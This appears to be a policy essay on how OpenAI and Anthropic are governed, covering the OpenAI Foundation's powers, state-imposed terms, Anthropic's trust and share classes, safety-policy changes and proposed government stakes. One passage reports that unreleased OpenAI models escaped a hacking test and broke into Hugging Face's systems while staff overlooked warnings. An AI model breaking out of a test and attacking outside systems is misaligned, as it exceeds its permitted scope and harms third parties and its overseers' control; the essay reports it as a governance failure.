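At first every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, also sat on the company's board. This overlap weakens the Foundation's main power, because directors who want to restrain the company must overrule or dismiss themselves. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). That was too strong, since the board had tried to do so in 2023, but nearly all the directors who tried had since left. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the remaining directors as largely deferring to Altman.

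The Safety and Security Committee has the most specific power. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also agreed to give the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority is public.

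All shareholders now share in the company's growth without limit. The Foundation's 26% stake, valued at $130 billion, implies a total value of $500 billion. If that grew to $10 trillion with no new shares, the other owners would hold $7.4 trillion, whereas under the old structure anything above their caps would have gone to the nonprofit. The new structure is probably better for the Foundation if OpenAI does moderately well, because 26% is far more than 2%, but it may be worse if OpenAI does extremely well, which is the case the caps were meant for.

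A warrant is meant to make up some of the difference. It gives the Foundation more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain points out that the warrant gives the Foundation a financial reason to prefer speed, which could influence the committee that decides whether to delay a model. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the warrant or the old caps for outsiders to compare their value.

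The public also gets nothing from the Foundation's shares until the Foundation spends money. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI's risks, but gave no timetable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that the Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025. In March 2026, the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, a minimum equal to less than 1% of its holdings.

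### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

The California Attorney General's Office set out the state's terms in its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed and which either side can enforce in a San Francisco court. Delaware issued a statement of no objection with nearly the same conditions, summarised in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) published a review of OpenAI's compliance with these terms, written by staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. The reviewers marked a term as presumed kept where they knew of no breach but could not check.

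| What OpenAI agreed to | Not For Private Gain's view, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Both headquarters stay in California (California's terms only) | Kept |
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | Kept |
| The company has the same mission as the Foundation | Kept |
| The company publishes the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, and follows it | Kept |
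| Foundation directors owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public | Presumed kept |
| The Foundation uses its charitable assets for its charitable purpose | Presumed kept |
| The Foundation must approve any change of mission, sale of the company or its main assets, and four other steps | Presumed kept |
| On safety and security, directors consider only the mission | In doubt |
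| The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation and has an approval right | Presumed kept |
| Its chair stays off the company's board but observes its meetings | Presumed kept |
| The committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Kept |
| OpenAI keeps working to reduce risks to teenagers and others | Partly kept |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff, technology and services it needs, free | In doubt |
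| Within a year, a second director sits only on the Foundation's board | Not yet due |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | In doubt |
| The company has conflict-of-interest policies and three committees of independent directors | Unclear |
| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | Not yet due |
| OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general's staff regularly | Presumed kept |
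| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, of mission or of its own rights | Presumed kept |
| Directors on both boards train yearly on their separate duties | Presumed kept |

California may also hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine any change that requires notice.

The most important term bars OpenAI's directors from considering stockholders' interests in safety and security decisions, so the usual PBC balancing does not apply. The company's charter adds that directors who follow this rule have met their duties and cannot be liable for doing so. An investor who lost money because OpenAI held back a dangerous model would therefore have almost no case against the directors. If the directors ignored the rule and the Foundation failed to remove them, for example, the attorneys general could act through the Foundation.

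OpenAI has never published a definition of a safety or security issue, except to say that it includes every matter the committee decides. The rule does not cover other areas where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. It also governs directors' reasons, which outsiders can rarely see. A director who wants a quick release can argue in good faith that wide access to the model benefits humanity, or that its revenue will pay for safer research. Daniel Mudd defended Fannie Mae's riskier lending in much the same way.

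### The first year under the terms

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had delayed others by requesting more information. He said the company had not pushed back. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models were involved or how long the delays lasted.

The testimony came from a lawsuit by Musk, a co-founder and early donor, who accused Altman and Brockman of breaking an agreement made when they founded OpenAI. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, and the 2025 structure stayed in place. His loss leaves the attorneys general as the main outsiders with power over OpenAI's mission.

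Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation had hired people to make grants, but Not For Private Gain found no sign of staff to help it oversee the company. The committee's members are part-time, so they probably depend on the company for most of what they know. OFHEO thought Fannie Mae wanted its regulator to depend on it in the same way.

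In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 AI agents took part. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

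OpenAI called the incident a potential "warning shot". It put the Safety and Security Committee in charge of overseeing its investigation, promised new safeguards, and slowed some training while it adopted them. California's attorney general opened an inquiry. Not For Private Gain cites the attack as a reason to doubt that OpenAI follows the mission-only rule. The attack shows poor monitoring and bad judgement, but directors who thought only of the mission could have failed in the same ways. It is better evidence about how far the committee's oversight extends. The harm happened during testing, so the committee's power to stop a release could not have prevented it, and nobody has said whether the committee knew of the earlier warnings.

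In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked at the US government's AI standards centre, to its board and to the committee. Christiano has no vote on the company's board, so his appointment met the requirement for a second separate director about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, an unsigned and hostile assessment from October 2026, objected that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards.

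The independence of those nine is also in dispute. Two directors who joined in July run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. The restructuring terms let the company's board decide who counts as independent, so a director with such ties may still qualify. The attorneys general can question the board's decision but did not set a stricter test.

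### When a rival releases a riskier model

OpenAI decides whether a model is safe to release under its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards that each requires. Since April 2025, the framework has allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the chance of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

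The reasoning depends on how much risk OpenAI's model adds. If anyone can already use a rival's model without safeguards to help build a weapon, strict limits on OpenAI's model may inconvenience honest users and prevent little harm. This argument is strongest when OpenAI's model is no more capable than the rival's. It is weaker if OpenAI's model is better, or if one more source makes dangerous help easier to find.

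The clause also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. A company that only has to stay safer than its worst competitor can keep that promise while steadily weakening its safeguards. Fannie Mae faced similar pressure from its competitors in 2005. OpenAI's conditions are stricter than anything Fannie Mae had, and outsiders could object to an adjustment because OpenAI would have to announce it. But OpenAI itself judges whether the other conditions hold.

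The attorneys general's terms should limit how OpenAI uses the clause. Directors could not lower safeguards to keep customers, and the committee could insist on the old ones. In contrast to the clause, the OpenAI Charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The company's certificate of incorporation omits this promise, so Not For Private Gain doubts that it is legally binding.

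The framework is also out of date. By September 2026, OpenAI had not updated it for 17 months, although it had promised to review it at least once a year. The framework set no safeguards for models with critical abilities, the highest category, because OpenAI had planned to write them before any model reached that level. In August, the company judged that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability, so it had to devise the safeguards while already developing the model.

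### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Most critics expect OpenAI's directors to do too little for its mission, but Fried and Reiter argue that such directors may also do too much, harming both the investors and the mission. They know of only one earlier company, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, that let self-appointed directors override its investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit.

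When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board, with nine of the eleven seats held by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and for protecting its brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the finances and operations. The arrangement operated out of public view for two decades. The directors say their objections stopped the closure of a Vermont factory in 2008.

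In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because its directors did not want the ice cream sold in the occupied territories. Several American states responded by selling their shares in its parent company, Unilever. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board nearly destroyed the company, Altman stayed, and several of the researchers most concerned about safety later left.

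The two boards failed for different reasons. Ben & Jerry's directors had authority over only part of the business, so Unilever could bypass them, though they claimed this broke the merger agreement. OpenAI's directors had full legal control in 2023 but could not keep the staff. The 2025 structure is more like Ben & Jerry's than the old one was, since the Foundation now has special authority over one area while the company runs the rest. But the Foundation also appoints the company's whole board, a power Unilever never gave Ben & Jerry's directors.

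The evidence of harm is also weaker than the comparison suggests. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it published disappointing results in the same period. OpenAI's investors lost nothing in the end, and two years later the company was worth about $500 billion. Fried and Reiter say only that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe. The researchers who left might have gone anyway, and some started their own companies, which could turn out to be safer. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.

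*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, reads the Ben & Jerry's case the other way, blaming a parent company that nobody could restrain. Later events support this reading. When Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in 2025, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors' terms, which forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben & Jerry’s board* (2026) reports that Magnum accused Mittal of serious misconduct, while the co-founder Ben Cohen said the company was "dismantling" the board. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

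OpenAI's investors could not do the same on their own. The Foundation would have to approve any bylaw change that disproportionately weakened its rights, and notify the attorneys general before agreeing to a material reduction in them. The Foundation is therefore harder to remove than Ben & Jerry's directors were, as long as it wants to keep its powers and the attorneys general hold it to the terms.

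Fried and Reiter do not expect another crisis like 2023 soon. They presume that OpenAI chose its new directors partly because they would behave differently from their predecessors, and note that rivals have caught up, so a pause at OpenAI alone would achieve less. Like the usual critics, they think the directors may well put profit or growth before the mission in the short run. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports Fried's view that if investors balk at the structure, OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 terms.

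## Anthropic: an independent trust in a listed company

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a for-profit company. No charity controls it, so state attorneys general had no nonprofit to protect when it raised money, and no occasion to set terms. Its certificate of incorporation defines its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In 2023 the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

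Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so its trust now has to work in a company with public shareholders. OpenAI has not yet tried this.

### Five classes of shares

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus with the SEC. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, Anthropic calls its structure "novel". The structure separates the right to share in profits from the right to vote, and divides the voting rights among several groups.

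| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders, among others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
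| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The co-founders own too little of the company to control it with ordinary shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the profits but still 50.1% of the general vote. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power.

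Public shareholders can decide a general vote only if the founders are divided. When most of the co-founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. If 60% of the Class A votes favoured a proposal, so would 60% of the Class F votes, and it would pass.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% after the offering. Neither can vote on general matters, but companies can have influence without votes. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023, yet its job offers helped the staff defeat the board. Anthropic's suppliers also have contractual rights over when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner points out that having these rights does not mean a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

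### Who decides what

The board has seven seats, and press accounts usually attribute four of them to the trust. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that for one of the four, the trust nominates the director, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent to the person's appointment or removal.

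| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Three directors | The founders, through the general vote |
| Three directors | The trust alone |
| The seventh director | The trust nominates, and the nominating committee must consent |
| New trustees | The existing trustees, after notifying the nominating committee |
| Shareholder proposals | The founders, or the public if the founders are split |
| Strategy and daily management | Executives, supervised by the board |

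If the trustees concluded that Anthropic was releasing models recklessly, they could replace three directors at once. The founders' three would stay, and the trustees could not remove the seventh without the committee's consent. The seventh director would decide whether the new directors had a majority. The founders could not fill that seat on their own either, so each side can block the other. A stalemate favours the founders, because they run the company in the meantime.

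Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a company's board nominees. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL, Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", and it has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. The trust's power therefore legally allows a founder to sit on the committee that can veto the trust's fourth director.

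The consent condition may be new. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) summarizes the charter in force before the listing. It lists four seats that the trust filled and mentions no need for anyone's consent.

### Ending or overruling the trust

Before the listing, Fried and Reiter wrote that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust and remove its directors. Fortune (2026) reported that they considered Anthropic the better model because this right guards against directors who would wreck the company for its mission. People who worry about profit overriding the mission see the same right as the trust's main weakness.

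The right was hard to find in public documents. loops found that, under the charter, turning the trust's share into ordinary stock required the consent of both the trust and a supermajority of several other classes. The power to dissolve the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

The structure set out for the listing lets insiders overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI companies, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees can do this together. The employees' part matters because their Class E stock otherwise gives them a vote on very little. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff overruled the directors by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its staff a formal vote on a similar question, and the founders cannot overrule the trust without them.

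Whether that protects the mission depends on what the employees want at the time. Many may have joined because of the company's stated concern for safety, and they could refuse to help the founders get rid of the trust. But they are also likely to own shares, and a trust that held back a profitable model would cost them money.

The trust's share has no expiry date, while the founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slow down a hostile bidder because the bidder can replace only some of the directors each year. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after the founders' share lapses.

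Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share passing to another holder. KSL reported that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That is a weak safeguard, since Delaware law lets a PBC's directors favour the mission but seldom requires them to.

### What the trust has done so far

The trust acquired its power in stages and was slow to use it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. A 2024 update to the post records that the trust chose one of five directors that year and was due to choose three by November.

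In practice the trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, giving it four of the seven seats. Its other appointees were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House; and Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent. Kreps resigned in May, and by early October the trustees had not replaced him.

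With the seat empty, the board had three directors chosen by the trust, one elected by investors, and Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. Under the charter of the time, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have broken a tie between the trust's three directors and the other three. The trust therefore had a working majority for about a month, and lost it because its own trustees left the seat empty.

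The trustees choose their successors by majority vote and serve renewable one-year terms. In October 2026 there were four of them, with one place vacant:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, an economist, chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014.
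- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national security.

Bernanke joined in June. He chaired the Federal Reserve when it bought Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's debt after the 2008 rescue, and Anthropic highlighted his role in the financial crisis when it announced his appointment. He has seen closely how a private company's failure can become a public expense, but his experience is with financial risk.

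The other appointments follow the same pattern. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, became a trustee, Anthropic reported that Shah praised his background in "law, governance, and international affairs". Cuéllar has since left the trust. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first five trustees in 2023, but none of the four trustees in October had made their name in AI safety.

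This is a fair criticism, though trustees mostly pick directors, and experience of running institutions helps with that. They also have to judge whether the executives' account of a model's dangers is right, and for that they depend on the company or on advisers. The company has given trustees its reports on a new model's abilities and safeguards before the model's release, and has consulted them on changes to its safety policy. Receiving these reports does not give trustees the power to stop a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says that Anthropic expressly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy in its prospectus.

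### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation

The strongest argument that the trust binds Anthropic is the trust's independence. Anthropic's trustees are separate from its directors, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the OpenAI company's board. The trustees also gain nothing if Anthropic's share price rises, whereas the Foundation gains if OpenAI's does. Anthropic's founders cannot elect its whole board, however many general votes they have.

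OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on who can stop a model, because its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, but its powers are less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI and law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had not seen any explicit requirement to leave decisions about halting a release to the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks the filing does show who can pause a release, and wants investors to test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target.

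Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, makes a related point in Ortutay's article. Trustees who object to a decision can only try to replace directors, and they may not have the power to replace most of the board. No outside official can make them try. California and Delaware can hold OpenAI to written terms, but Anthropic has no such agreement with any state.

The trust depends heavily on who its trustees are, which Frazier called "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's executives picked the first five. Trustees have since chosen their own successors, which weakens the connection to the founders over time, provided the trustees fill vacant seats.

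### What the listing changed

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. It raised a record $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion in a private sale to business partners, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the shares rose 17% on the first day. They closed at $88.91 on the second day. Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune that they fell below the offer price within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price.

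Shareholders cannot vote the founders out if the share price falls, but the founders would still lose money. At the offer price, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion, and the fifth that each plans to keep was worth about $4 billion. Employees paid partly in shares have a similar interest in the price, and Anthropic needs to keep them.

The listing also let more shareholders sue over how Anthropic balances profit and mission. While the company was private, a shareholder needed 2% of the shares to sue, worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing. Now $2 million worth is enough, which is about 24,100 shares at the offer price. Pension funds and other large investors can easily hold that many, although they are more likely to complain that the company gave up too much profit than too little.

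Anthropic has tried to warn such investors off. In its prospectus, it lists the risks from its governance structure under their own heading and tells Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. It also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anyone who bought shares after reading these warnings would find it harder to argue that Anthropic had hidden its priorities. Mowshowitz nonetheless thinks the company tried to sound as normal as possible, and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

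Gadinis expects the listing to make Anthropic more open, because investors ask questions and companies want their trust. Securities law also requires much more disclosure than the report that a PBC owes its stockholders every two years. But those disclosures are designed to help investors value the shares, and investors may not ask about harm to others.

Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a Public Benefit Fund, and has put in 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. When Sallie Mae became fully private, the public received warrants over 1% of its stock. The OpenAI Foundation has a much larger stake, 26%, and also controls OpenAI, while Anthropic's fund holds non-voting shares. The public's benefit from the fund will depend on how much it gives away, and when. Like the OpenAI Foundation's holdings, the fund will be worth most if the company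 grows quickly.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's leaders have called for the industry to slow the development of the most advanced AI, which they call pacing the frontier. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will unilaterally accept outside evaluators inside the company, but will carry out the rest of the policy only if the whole industry does. The company also says in the prospectus that recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI, is central to its plans, and that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

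Anthropic had already made its safety policy more dependent on its competitors. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A revision on 24 February 2026 dropped that unilateral promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought every developer should do. The company now promises to delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

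A serious argument for this condition is that if Anthropic stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the revenue and models that its safety research depends on. But if three developers are nearly level and each promises to slow down only if it is clearly ahead, none will slow down, even if all three think the risk is high. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is leading.

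OpenAI's clause on rivals covers only the safeguards for a particular model, while Anthropic's condition concerns whether to keep building at all. Both give a company a reason to follow the market, and its directors can present that reason as serving the mission, as Fannie Mae's directors did in 2005.

Anthropic revised the policy seven weeks before Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust's directors a majority, so the revision does not show what a board led by them would accept. A better test will come if the company's rivals fall behind and the policy's condition for a delay is met.

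Competition could also weaken the limits on what models will do for users. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asked in Ortutay's article whether American developers would rethink their guardrails as they lose customers to Chinese models that answer almost anything.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week that it loosened its scaling policy, Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. A contract the two signed in 2025, worth up to $200 million, barred the use of the model for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree.

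Dario Amodei refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on military systems. The label threatened far more than the contract, because defence contractors would have to keep Claude out of their military work. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures that month. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under another law.

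The refusal is the clearest case of Anthropic risking a large loss over its own principles. It also brought the company considerable public support, so the net loss is hard to estimate. Since the chief executive made the decision, it is better evidence about the founders than about the trust, and a later chief executive might choose otherwise.

The Pentagon argued that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful military uses to allow. Congress could have settled such a question with Fannie Mae by amending its charter. Anthropic wrote its own mission and terms, so the government could only take its business elsewhere or punish the company. USEC was in the opposite position in 1999, when it asked for $200 million to keep doing a national-security job that the government badly wanted done.

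## Government support for AI developers: loan guarantees, equity stakes and expected rescue

Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By June President Trump was talking about making the government a part-owner of the company, along with OpenAI and xAI. None of the three has a charter from Congress, and no law requires the government to pay their debts. They could still have an implicit guarantee, as Fannie Mae did, if their lenders and suppliers expect a rescue.

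### OpenAI's request for federal help

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told the Wall Street Journal that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance chips for data centres. A backstop is a government commitment to cover losses or debts if private money falls short. When asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar said, "Exactly." Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, later quoted the exchange in a letter to Sam Altman.

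Friar withdrew the word "backstop" within hours, writing that it had "muddied the point", according to ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, promised "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the country had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. The next day Altman denied that OpenAI wanted government guarantees for its data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). Unnamed officials then said that the idea was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

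OpenAI had nevertheless asked for public money in writing nine days before Friar's interview. Lehane (2025), its chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. The letter asked for two kinds of help:

- Congress would extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers, AI data centres and parts for the electricity grid.
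- The government would offer manufacturers grants, shared costs, loans or loan guarantees, to speed up the supply of transformers and other scarce components.

The letter is consistent with Altman's denial because it sought guarantees for manufacturers, not for OpenAI's data centres. The tax credit, however, would have applied to the data centres.

A tax credit and a loan guarantee affect risk differently. A 35% credit cuts the cost of $10 billion of equipment by $3.5 billion, whether the data centre succeeds or fails. The credit may encourage companies to build too much, but the owners can still lose the other $6.5 billion.

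The government pays nothing when it signs a loan guarantee and pays later only if the project fails, but it still takes on an expected loss. Suppose a builder borrows $10 billion for a year to buy chips. Lenders could earn 4% elsewhere, and they see a one-in-ten chance of a default in which they would recover only $5 billion. They would have to charge 10% to earn the same 4% on average. With a federal guarantee they would accept 4%, which saves the builder $600 million if the project succeeds, or $540 million on average. The public's expected loss is also $540 million.

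Warren wrote to the White House on 18 November to ask whether officials had planned any "explicit or implicit backstop" for an AI company (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Sacks had not replied by late January, when Warren wrote to Altman. She pointed out that he had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's data centres but not for the industry, and that OpenAI would gain a great deal from industry-wide support. She suspected OpenAI of deliberately entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have to step in. OpenAI's requests for support are weak evidence of such a plan, since any company with large building projects would like a tax credit.

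### Proposals for a public stake

By spring 2026 the discussion had moved from guarantees to ownership. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), first published in April, proposed a Public Wealth Fund. According to The Decoder, the fund would buy diversified assets in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open who would finance it.

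On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, take seats on the boards and pay dividends to Americans. Three days later Trump said of the AI companies, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." Lichtenberg (2026) reported both proposals in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, and wrote that Altman had been pitching a government stake privately well before Sanders went public. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, warned that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion".

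In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of its shares. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. Sanders has proposed a 50% stake, which would be worth ten times as much. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* described the talks as very preliminary and reported that other developers would give a similar share under the plan. Anthropic and the White House had held no such talks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Anthropic has instead pledged stock to its own Public Benefit Fund.

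The usual precedent is the 9.9% stake the government took in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, during a general rally in chip stocks. When TIME asked Trump, in an interview published on 1 October, why the government did not take shares in AI developers too, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also ruled out nationalising them and put the gain on Intel at about $60 billion.

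The government's stake in Intel is an imperfect guide to how it would support AI developers. It acquired the stake under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip manufacturing, while Axios expected a deal with AI developers to need a new act of Congress. The stake has also done well so far, so it is little evidence of how the government would treat a company whose shares were collapsing. By early December 2026 neither the government nor the developers had announced a stake or a guarantee.

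### The government as shareholder and regulator

Altman presents a public stake as a way to share the gains from AI, and Sanders argues for one on similar grounds. Defenders of the government's existing stakes add that taxpayers should get a return on subsidies. Lichtenberg replies that a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year is "a bailout in a blazer". It would be a bailout if the government bought new shares, because its money would go into the company. That is less true of donated shares or Sanders's tax, which would cost the Treasury nothing and give the company no cash.

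Even a free stake could change how the government behaves. Quartz described Warren's concern that a government invested in OpenAI or Anthropic would have reason to rescue them and to be lenient on safety rules. Axios pointed out that the White House was already deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, and that the government, as a shareholder, would lose money by delaying one.

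If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 2%, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $850 million, a modest sum. The government already has a larger interest in the company's long-run success through the corporate income tax, which takes 21% of profits. But a share price is public and changes daily, and Trump's remarks about Intel suggest that a president will claim credit when it rises. With a 50% stake, the government would lose $8.5 billion from the same delay, although it would also have votes and board seats it could use to insist on caution.

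Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac offer some evidence of how governments use such power. Once they were in conservatorship, Congress raised their fees to help pay for an unrelated tax cut, and their regulator later made himself chairman of both boards. These examples support Warren's concern that ownership compromises supervision, and they also show a government using a company for its own purposes. If the government had held votes in Anthropic during the Pentagon dispute, it could have used them to press for the terms that Anthropic refused. Quartz adds that foreign customers might come to distrust American AI as Washington distrusted the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.

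Some critics would simply tax the companies. Neither a tax on all of them nor the diversified fund that OpenAI described in April would give the government a special reason to protect any one company. A stake in a few named developers, as in the July proposal, would give it much more reason to favour them over their rivals.

Another approach is to attach conditions to public support. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) recalls that from 1862 Congress gave railway companies land and 30-year loans. The companies also sold their own bonds secured on the same assets. The government got special rates for its own freight, but farmers in towns with a single line paid whatever the railway charged. Congress created a regulator to prohibit unfair discrimination only in 1887. The article concludes that publicly financed AI infrastructure should be open to all on fair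 terms. That would address monopoly pricing, but it would not make models safer, and a duty to serve everyone could conflict with limits on dangerous uses.

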